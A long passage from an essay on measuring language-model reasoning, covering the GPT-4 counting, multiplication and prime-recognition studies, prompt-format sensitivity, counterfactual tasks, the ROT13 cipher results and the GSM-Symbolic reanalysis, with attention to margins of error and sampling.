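The 21 problems were not a random sample of simple reasoning problems. At least two of them, on scheduling and seating, came from an earlier article by Arkoudas in which GPT-3.5 had already failed them, so the set probably leans towards questions that this family of models tends to get wrong. If the sample had been random, with one attempt at each problem, a score of zero would give a Wilson interval for the success rate from 0% to about 15%, which is dismal but still compatible with occasional success.

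Arkoudas expected to be accused of cherry-picking and replied that the paper makes no statistical claim about a population. He argued that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car does not care that the other three are fine, and that an engineer debugging a program is right to look only for bugs. This is a good defence of his case against one of the two claims he set out to refute, that GPT-4 reasons well enough to be used as a ready-made component in science, medicine and engineering. A handful of elementary failures is enough to reject a model for work in which nearly every answer has to be right.

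The other claim was that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person. Testing it requires comparing how often GPT-4 and people solve the same problems, and Arkoudas gave no results from people. The claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning is stronger still, since one sound deduction would refute it, and Arkoudas's transcripts contain some. In a murder puzzle with three possible culprits, GPT-4 named the wrong one but correctly ruled out another from the premises. The problems are good evidence that GPT-4's reasoning was unreliable in 2023, and later experiments measured how unreliable it was at tasks such as counting and multiplication.

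### Competence and performance

Even researchers who agree on a failure rate may disagree about what the failures mean. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models. Performance is how closely a system meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail because of nerves despite knowing the subject.

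Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study models usually apply the distinction in only one direction. Such researchers question whether a success shows real ability, but take a failure at face value. In one of Millière and Rathkopf's examples, an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, people handled the grammar of sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that the models lacked the ability.

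Arkoudas accepts the distinction but denies that it excuses GPT-4's errors. Performance errors are slips that people make when they are careless or tired, and that they correct immediately. GPT-4 repeated its errors after Arkoudas had pointed them out, and some of its answers contained both a statement and its opposite. Arkoudas argues that a person who did this consistently would lack basic concepts, such as what it means for one statement to follow from another.

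This argument relies on an analogy with people, which Millière and Rathkopf question. The subset problem shows how hard it can be to decide whether a failure reflects an inability to reason. GPT-4 first wrote a short program to count the subsets that add up to 37. The program is correct and would have returned zero, but GPT-4 made up its output instead of running it. A defender can say that GPT-4 had a correct method and lacked only a means of checking all 2,048 subsets. A critic can reply that anyone who could reason would have noticed that all the numbers were even, and would not have listed subsets containing numbers that weren't there.

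One weakness of this defence is that if a researcher can always blame some obstacle, no failure will count against a model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a fair condition: a failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. Researchers can often test the alternative explanation by removing the supposed obstacle, as Lampinen did. For the subset problem, that would mean letting GPT-4 run its program. If it then answered correctly, the calculation would have been the obstacle, although the critic could still say that GPT-4 had missed the easy argument.

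### A computer-checked proof in 2026

In the 2023 interview, Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. Bubeck thought such a proof would be an unambiguous demonstration, and imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof would be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and perhaps no human would understand it.

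Something close to this happened in November 2026. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of some 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct. They also checked that the theorem in the code was the standard Riemann hypothesis, according to the Chinese news site 科学网 (*“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, 2026).

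The proof establishes that Alpöge and Claude proved this theorem. Unlike the stacked-eggs answer, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether it is good enough, and Claude cannot have copied a known proof because there was none. The proof would be just as conclusive if a thousand earlier attempts had failed, so it provides little evidence of how often Claude would succeed with other open problems, or how it would do without a number theorist. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

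Estimating a success rate requires a list of all the problems attempted, including the unsolved ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives such a count for a different system. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It classed 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, so a success rate for "open problems" means little without details of the problems and how the system worked on them. A rate of 6% is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and a mathematician with a proof checker can discard the failed attempts. But someone who asks a model whether Mable was alive at noon, and has no way to check the answer, needs a far higher rate.

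## Controlled experiments on simple tasks: counting, sorting, multiplying and recognising primes

Finding out how often GPT-4 miscounts, and what makes errors more likely, requires an experiment, because a printed conversation shows only a single case. Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran such experiments on counting, sorting, multiplication and two similar tasks. A short program can calculate the right answers, so nobody has to judge the responses. A computer also draws each input at random from a very large population, which keeps the tester from picking out failures and makes it unlikely that GPT-4 saw the same question in training. The researchers generally tested GPT-4 on each version of a task 500 times, with a new input each time, and published all of the roughly 37,000 responses.

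### Counting mangoes

In the baseline version of the counting task, the question came before the list, and "mango" and "peach" were equally likely to appear. Ball and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, either replacing the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", making "mango" appear 70% of the time, or putting the question after the list.

| Length of list | Baseline | Other words | 70/30 mix | Question after the list |
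|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

Longer lists are harder, as expected, but even on lists of 20, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 30% to 76% depending on details that would hardly matter to a person counting. The effects of these details also varied with the length of the list. Changing the words made no significant difference on lists of 10 but lowered accuracy by almost 19 points on lists of 20. The 70/30 mix lowered accuracy on the three shorter lengths and raised it on the two longer ones. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of a change once and correct for it afterwards.

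On baseline lists of 20, GPT-4 gave 259 wrong answers, 248 of them too low. Its average answer was 10.04 and the average true count was 10.57, which implies that most of the wrong answers were off by one. GPT-4 would have scored much higher under a rule that accepted near misses.

To check that the differences were not due to luck in the draw of the lists, Ball and colleagues used the chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers of right and wrong answers with those one would expect if a change had no effect. On lists of 20, GPT-4 was right 241 times out of 500 with the question first and 381 times with the question last. That makes 622 correct answers out of 1,000. If the position of the question made no difference, one would expect about 311 right and 189 wrong answers in each version. All four observed numbers are 70 away from these. The test squares each gap, divides it by the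 expected number and adds up the results:

χ² = 70²/311 + 70²/311 + 70²/189 + 70²/189 = 83.4

If the position made no difference, the value would exceed 3.8 by chance only 5% of the time. Ball and colleagues report 82.2, which the formula gives with a standard small correction. The probability of getting a value that large by chance is about 1 in 10^19. Of their 15 comparisons between the baseline and a variant, 14 were statistically significant.

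### Medians, sorting and multiplication

Three other tasks used lists of numbers. GPT-4 had to find the largest number, find the median (the middle number when the list is in order) or sort the whole list. The lists contained either amounts with two decimal places, two-digit whole numbers, or names paired with dollar amounts. These are the results for lists of 21:

| Task | Amounts with decimals | Two-digit whole numbers | Names with amounts |
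|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest | 94.4% | 100% | 86.6% |
| Find the median | 35.9% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| Sort the list | 88.3% | 99.8% | 15.0% |

Adding names raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 36% to 66% and cut its accuracy at sorting from 88% to 15%. A person who can sort a list can also find its median by picking the middle number. GPT-4 sorted most of the lists of plain amounts correctly but found the median of only about a third, possibly because it can work through a sorting task as it writes out the list but has to produce a median all at once. That doesn't explain why the pattern reverses when the amounts have names. Whatever the reason, a high score for sorting would have been a poor basis for the fourth step of generalisation, to other tasks that seem to need the same ability.

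GPT-4 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly every time, but it was right only 55.2% of the time with three-digit numbers, 3.2% with four-digit numbers and never with five-digit numbers. The order of the numbers sometimes mattered. GPT-4 was right 80.0% of the time when it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, and 69% of the time when the two-digit number came first. This difference is statistically significant, as is a similar one for five-digit and two-digit numbers. Ball and colleagues found no significant difference for the other three pairs they compared.

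The wrong products often look plausible. When asked to multiply 6438 by 9038, GPT-4 answered 58,169,844. The correct answer is 58,186,644. Ball and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dziri and others, who found that the first two and last two digits of GPT-4's four-digit products were almost always right. A model can work out these digits from the first and last digits of the two numbers, without doing the full multiplication.

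### A margin of error that includes the wording

Suppose that Ball and colleagues had run only the baseline version and reported that GPT-4 counts correctly in lists of 20 items 48.2% of the time. With 500 trials, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.482 × 0.518 / 500) = 0.044

or 4.4 points. The other three versions of the task scored 29.6%, 30.8% and 76.2%, all far outside that range.

To cover counting in lists of 20 more generally, a margin of error has to treat both the list and the version of the task as random effects. Ball and colleagues don't calculate this margin, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate.

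1. The mean of the four scores is 46.2%.
2. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, is 21.7 points.
3. The standard error of the mean is 21.7 / √4 = 10.9 points.
4. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of about 35 points.

The interval runs from about 12% to 81% and is about eight times as wide as the usual one. Testing more versions would help narrow it, but running more trials of each version would make little difference, because the random choice of lists accounts for only about 1% of the variance between the four scores.

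This calculation is only an illustration. Ball and colleagues chose the four versions by hand, perhaps because they expected them to make a difference, so the versions are not a random sample. It isn't clear what the full population should include, such as whether lists in which 99% of the words are "mango" or questions in French would count. Four scores also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. Without the version that puts the question last, the standard deviation would have been 10.4 points, less than half as large. By the usual statistical standard, the four scores are compatible with a true standard deviation as low as 12 points. Even then, the margin would be about 12 points, almost three times the usual one.

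### How much the experiments prove

Some of the changes may be less trivial than they look. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, explain that most language models process a prompt in order and cannot use later text when processing earlier text. A model can therefore use the instruction to count mangoes while processing the list of fruit only if the question comes first. A person with the list on paper can read the question last and then look at the list again.

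This mechanism could explain why the position of the question matters, but it suggests that putting the question first should help, and GPT-4 did better with the question last. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) also places a document before the question about it, because earlier experiments had found that this order works better. Leviathan and colleagues avoid the choice by giving the model the whole prompt twice. They tried this with seven models that answered without reasoning first, and it significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had to name the 25th person in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. A tester who gave the prompt only once might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

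The objection about order is a good reason not to call that change trivial, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 counts correctly at a certain rate. It also doesn't apply to the switch from fruit to airedales and aspidistras, which left the order unchanged.

Another objection is that GPT-4 had to answer without a chain of thought and without tools. A user could have told it to number the mangoes one by one, or to write and run a program. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such methods might have improved the scores, but reply that they weren't looking for the best way to make GPT-4 count. They add that deciding when to use a tool is itself a task at which a model may succeed with one wording and fail with another.

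The tasks may also be unusually hard for transformer models such as GPT-4. A transformer calculates which parts of the text matter most for the next word, but every entry matters in counting and sorting. Ball and colleagues mention this as a limitation, along with the small number of tasks and changes they tried. Accuracy on questions about history or law might depend less on the wording.

The experiments have two weaknesses. First, the paper gives the temperature setting as 0.7 in one sentence and 0.9 in another. This makes the experiments harder to repeat exactly, but it could explain the differences between versions of a task only if those versions ran at different settings. Second, Ball and colleagues assume, without testing anyone, that the changes would not affect how well people do. This is surely right for counting airedales instead of mangoes, but it is less obvious for sorting,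 since people might well make more mistakes when they have to copy a name with every amount.

Ball and colleagues conclude that their results vary too much to give a yes or no answer on whether language models can count. They accept that the problem may be larger, smaller or negligible for other tasks, but place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to ignore it. This seems fair because trying a few more wordings usually takes little effort. They also make the stronger claim that accuracy cannot be assumed to generalise "beyond the precise conditions studied" without evidence. Their own results provide some evidence that it can generalise. When GPT-4 had to find the largest number in a list, it scored between 86.6% and 100% on all nine combinations of list type and length. The claim that it usually found the largest number in lists of up to 21 therefore held under every change they made,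 although a claim that it did so 97% of the time would not have.

### Newer models on the same kinds of task

Newer models do much better at the problem sizes where GPT-4 failed. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports how well Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models count the items in lists of up to 20. Accuracy was 78% for the model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. Counting every item is probably easier than counting only the mangoes in a list that also contains peaches. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models multiplied eight-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, but every model failed at 15 digits.

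*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on freshly generated problems, including 29 types of easy task such as arithmetic, counting and simple statistics. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, scored 88.2% on the easy tasks, and GPT-5 scored 97.3%. However, GPT-5 could use tools. Without them, its accuracy over the whole benchmark, which also includes much harder puzzles, fell by almost 17%.

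Such averages can hide large differences between inputs that look alike. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that anyone can download, using the same prompts for each, on counting the items in 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of the lists of 11. It tended to give an even number when the true count was odd. A Llama model from Meta usually counted too few, while OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, often gave one of a few mid-range numbers regardless of the list.

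The kind of word also mattered. All seven models counted random strings of letters and digits better than common English words, even though models break random strings into more fragments. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy was 92% on random strings and 70% on common words. So the problem with "airedale" and "aspidistra" may not be that they are rare or long, and what makes a list hard may differ between models.

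Ait Hou and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. When a model gave a wrong answer, a simple statistical method could recover the true count from this activity 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that the models often had the information they needed but failed to turn it into an answer, although the method doesn't show that they would otherwise have used that information.

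### Whether reasoning and tools solve the problem

Many newer models can write out a chain of thought before answering, which GPT-4 did not do in Ball and colleagues' experiments. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this helps with counting.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 short records, each giving a city and a score, through a long text and asked models to count them. In 12 pairs that compared a model with reasoning switched on to the same or a closely related model without it, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points, but it did not make the models reliable in long texts. One small Google model, Gemma-4 E4B, counted five records correctly in every passage of about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), but in only 43% of passages of 20,000 tokens.

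In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a string, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas, and measured how long the string could get before a model usually miscounted. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted reliably up to 317. For the 77 models that they could test with reasoning on and off, the median gain from reasoning was zero, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens.

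The results probably differ because the two studies asked models to count different things. A reasoning model can list distinct records one at a time, such as "Paris, 62; Lima, 48", and then count its list. With a row of identical letters, it has no way to link a note such as "17 so far" to a particular place in the row. So even the claim that reasoning helps models count depends on what they are counting.

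Dai and Fan tested 16 models on the same 11 combinations of symbol and separator, which also allows a better calculation than Ball and colleagues' four versions. One leading model counted up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). Across the whole experiment, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in counting limits (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between symbols and separators for 6%. The remaining 18% came from models reacting differently to the same change, and from chance. These shares are called variance components.

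The symbols and separators accounted for little of the variance, so the models kept roughly the same ranking whichever combination Dai and Fan used. A test with a single combination would have been a reasonable guide to which model counts further, but a bad guide to how far a given model can count. The ranking is this stable only when the models' limits differ a lot. Among six models whose limits were within a factor of three of one another, the model accounted for 39% of the variance and the symbols and separators for 30%.

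Tools make a larger difference than reasoning in arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested models on adding two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer. When Gemini could run code, it usually wrote a short program and did far better. It still made mistakes, either because it didn't use the program or because it copied the result wrongly. These mistakes support Ball and colleagues' reply about tools, though they were a much smaller problem than the one the tool solved.

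The same experiment shows how easily a tester could pick unrepresentative items by accident. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. A tester who happened to use numbers with 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy at addition. Bie and colleagues also tried several other wordings of the question, but none improved accuracy significantly.

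Sorting has been slower to improve. *SortBench* (2025) found that even reasoning models had trouble with longer lists, such as lists of random strings. All the tested models sometimes altered a long list while sorting it.

### Testing every item

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) proposes testing a model on every problem up to a certain size, instead of a sample, and reporting the largest size at which it makes no mistakes. Told to reply with only the answer, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, a total of 15,876 products. Its first failure was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. It failed much earlier on the simpler task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. It was right on every string of up to four digits but wrong on 11000.

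A random sample would probably miss a rare error of this kind. If GPT-5.2 got only one of the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127 wrong, a test of 500 random products would have about a 3% chance of including it. GPT-4's perfect score on 500 two-digit multiplications could also have missed errors. It is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.8%, or some 60 of the 8,100 possible products.

Testing every item removes the uncertainty about new items of the same kind, the second step of generalisation, but the result may still depend on how the prompt is worded. Sato repeated the multiplication test on Qwen2.5 models with five wordings. The largest size at which the 14-billion-parameter model made no mistakes ranged from 26 to 43, depending on the wording. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 21 or 22 with every wording. The effect of wording therefore has to be measured for each model.

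### The prime numbers that seemed to show a decline

The earlier experiments varied an input and found that it affected the results. A well-known study of GPT-4 went wrong because it tested whether the model could recognise primes (numbers with no divisors except 1 and themselves) using only prime numbers. In July 2023, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to confirm this.

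In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always called these prime as well, while the June version almost always called them composite. They argued that neither version could test whether a number is prime and that only the default guess had changed. In most cases the models did not do the necessary divisions. In one response, the March version listed the possible divisors of 19,997, stated that none of them worked and concluded that the number was prime.

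With 500 trials, the usual margin of error for the June version's score of 2.4% is only 1.3 points. That margin is correct for prime numbers in the range tested, but it doesn't cover composite numbers, and a claim about telling the two apart needs evidence on both.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. In the revised *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The table compares these results with two programs that each give the same answer every time. GPT-4's figures for composite numbers are calculated from the other two columns, assuming its accuracy on primes was the same in both versions of the study.

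| | 500 primes | 500 composites | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | about 70% | 84% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | almost 100% | 51% |

On the balanced test, the June version did no better than a program that always says "composite". But the March version did considerably better than guessing, which doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it called almost every composite number prime. The likely reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor chose hard composites. To rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, they excluded any number with a divisor below 30, which removed about 95% of the composites in their range of 1,000 to 20,000. If Chen and colleagues did not exclude these numbers, many of their composites would have been easy to recognise. The March version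 may therefore have been able to spot an even number or a multiple of five but not to test a difficult number properly.

The revised figures still show a large drop in accuracy, so the choice of numbers does not fully explain the first result. The drop does not by itself show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly change with further training. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step, but the June version often answered only yes or no. They think this partly explains the drop.

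The study's programming test had a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's answer would run as a program exactly as written, but not whether the program was correct. The June version tended to add text around its code, which made the answer fail the test even if the code was right. This was a real failure for someone whose software ran GPT-4's answers automatically, but to support a claim about GPT-4's ability to program, Chen and colleagues would have had to remove the extra text and then check what the code did.

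## Experiments that reword or alter benchmark questions

Counting fruit in a random list is an artificial task, so GPT-4's sensitivity to wording there might not carry over to established benchmarks. Several groups have tested this by altering benchmark questions. Some changed only the wording or layout of the prompt. Researchers call it prompt sensitivity when such a change affects a model's accuracy without altering the meaning of the request. Other groups changed the content of a question, such as the numbers in a word problem, while trying to keep the required skill the same.

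### Changing only the layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering of prompts without changing their wording. They tested GPT-3.5 and several Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. For each task, they measured the spread, the difference between a model's accuracy with the best and worst formats.

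On the task of identifying whether a stereotype in a short passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion, accuracy rose from 4% to 83% when the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" were removed. Most effects were much smaller. Across ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 points.

Sclar and colleagues did not include GPT-4 in their experiment. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats per task. The median spread between the best and worst formats was a modest 6.4 points, but the spread was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks and 56 on one.

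The spread somewhat overstates the effect of formatting because it compares the highest score with the lowest, and these differ partly by chance. Even if ten formats were equally good, a model with an accuracy of about 50% on 1,000 questions could show an average spread of up to 5 points. But chance can't explain all the results. Sclar and colleagues compared the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least 2 points, changing the format gave the other a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Giving every model the same format therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the format may suit one of them better.

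### Rewording the instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the task instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote new versions and a member of the team checked them, leaving about 200 usable wordings for each of 25 tasks. For another 14 tasks, they used 7 to 12 wordings that other researchers had written by hand. They tested 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters and, on a smaller scale, four OpenAI models. They left out GPT-4, partly because the full experiment would have cost thousands of dollars.

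A statistic called Kendall's W measures how similar the rankings of the models were across wordings. It is 1 if every wording produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. On ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. On one of the harder tasks, a model called T0pp came first and ninth out of 11 under the two wordings whose rankings differed most.

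No wording was best for every model. In prompts that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 46.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to combine a model's scores on different wordings of an instruction depends on what the result will be used for. A company that will put the same instruction in front of every request can look for the best wording and use the accuracy it gives. The average over many wordings is more relevant to a claim about how well a model handles the different ways people ask. On the rhyming task, one Falcon model scored 74% with its best wording and 17% on average.

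The best wording's score also needs checking on new questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 200 wordings, and a tester tries each wording on a different set of 100 questions. The highest score will typically be about 64%, purely by luck.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring rule

In one test, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two words was longer. It scored 4% without quotation marks around the words and 70% with them. The 4% is suspicious because guessing would give about 50%. Either GPT-3.5 almost always picked the shorter word or, more likely, it often gave the right answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise.

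*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid answer matching creates much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have measured. If the expected answer is "elephant" and a model writes "The longer word is elephant", a program that requires an exact match will mark it wrong. A new wording that prompts the model to reply in full sentences would then lower its score without affecting its ability to compare words. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on most of their tasks, which they conceded was somewhat strict but considered fair.

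Sclar and colleagues used two scoring methods, which allows a rough check of whether sensitivity to format comes only from answers in an unexpected form. The matching rule compared the beginning of the model's output with the expected answer. The probability rule ignored the written output and checked which of the permitted answers had the highest probability under the model. A single small change of format, such as a different separator, shifted accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under the matching rule and in 11% under the probability rule. The scoring method made a large difference, but a good deal of sensitivity remained when the form of the answer no longer mattered. The jump from 4% to 83% on the stereotype task was also measured with the probability rule, so answers in an unexpected form can't explain it.

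### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Rewording a question leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the answer may still get it right. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore changed the rules of familiar tasks so that the usual answer would be wrong but the method of finding the right one stayed much the same. One of these "counterfactual tasks" was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine.

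*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) includes an item based on this task, 75 + 48 in base 9. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. In the next column, 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, or one nine and three, so one writes 13, which gives 134. A model that adds in base 10 as usual will answer 123.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 such tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

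| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | GPT-4, usual | GPT-4, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base 10 | base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Work out what a Python program does | list positions start at 0 | positions start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | normal starting position | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | premises fit common sense | premises contradict it | 98.8% | 82.7% |
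| Complete a set in the card game SET | normal rules | one rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance with the pieces swapped. On the other tasks, it clearly kept some of its ability.

GPT-4 seems to have understood the changed rules. In a separate check, for example, it correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 succeeded on the usual versions partly by using procedures that worked only under familiar conditions.

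People would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first. Wu and colleagues accept this for people under time pressure. They expect that people with enough time could apply their knowledge of addition to the new base, but they did not test anyone. They also acknowledge that the altered questions may be inherently harder, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits.

Comparing bases helps separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82% on sums in base 8 and 23% on sums in base 9. Base 8 sums are no shorter than base 9 sums and require the same kind of carrying, so someone new to both would presumably find them about equally hard. But programmers use base 8, so GPT-4 had probably seen much more of it in training.

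When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its accuracy in base-9 addition also rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 39% with none to 67% with two and 88% with 16. The low initial score was therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could not add in base 9, but it is better evidence that the model lacked a general method of addition that it could apply to any base on request. Wu and colleagues do not treat reasoning and recitation as mutually exclusive. They found that models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too, so the ordinary scores were still somewhat informative about wider ability.

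Changing a puzzle's rules can add a difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested. Other researchers gave models letter puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", but with a shuffled alphabet, and took their failures as a sign that the models could not really reason by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the failures to trouble with counting. To find the letter that follows "l" in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, so it can recognize the analogy and still fail the item.

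### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues made a task unfamiliar without changing its rules. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet, and varied only how ordinary the decoded sentence was. Decoding works letter by letter, so the sentence's meaning should make no difference.

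GPT-4 correctly decoded the ROT13 message "Gur erfbyhgvba bs pbasyvpgf unf gb or onfrq ba gur gehgu" as "The resolution of conflicts has to be based on the truth." When the correct answer was the odder sentence "All escalation of functions had to be based on his focus," it wrote "conflicts" instead of "functions" and "proofs" instead of "focus". Its decoding accuracy was 51% when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

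McCoy and colleagues argue that language models lean towards probable text, even when a task has a single correct answer, because developers train them to predict text. People who decode messages also guess words from context, and some would no doubt make similar mistakes. A score on ordinary sentences doesn't establish that GPT-4 could apply the cipher's rule, since the same model would fail on most messages made up of unusual sentences, or of names and passwords.

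McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated the experiment with a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds was at least as wide, at 45 percentage points for o1 compared with 38 for GPT-4.

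### New names and numbers in grade-school problems

GPT-4's 92% on GSM-8K led researchers to ask whether models could solve the same problems with different details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the benchmark's questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks. They added conditions to keep the answers whole numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models on these sets, including GPT-4's successor GPT-4o but not GPT-4 itself.

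"GSM-Symbolic" tests models on versions of the GSM8K grade-school mathematics questions with different names and numbers. Changing the names made less difference than changing the numbers. When both changed, most models scored lower than on the original questions, and each model's accuracy varied between sets of altered questions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions may have been in the training data, and that the models match patterns rather than reason. They wouldn't expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics. However, they describe GPT-4o's drop in accuracy as negligible.

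In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the results and found that chance could explain most of them. GPT-4o got 95% of the original questions right and between about 91% and 98% on the 50 altered sets. With only 100 questions per set, ordinary arithmetic slips are enough to produce a range this wide. Of the 25 models, only three did significantly worse on the altered questions, and one did significantly better. Even if every model were equally accurate on the original and altered questions, about one in 25 would show a significant difference by chance.

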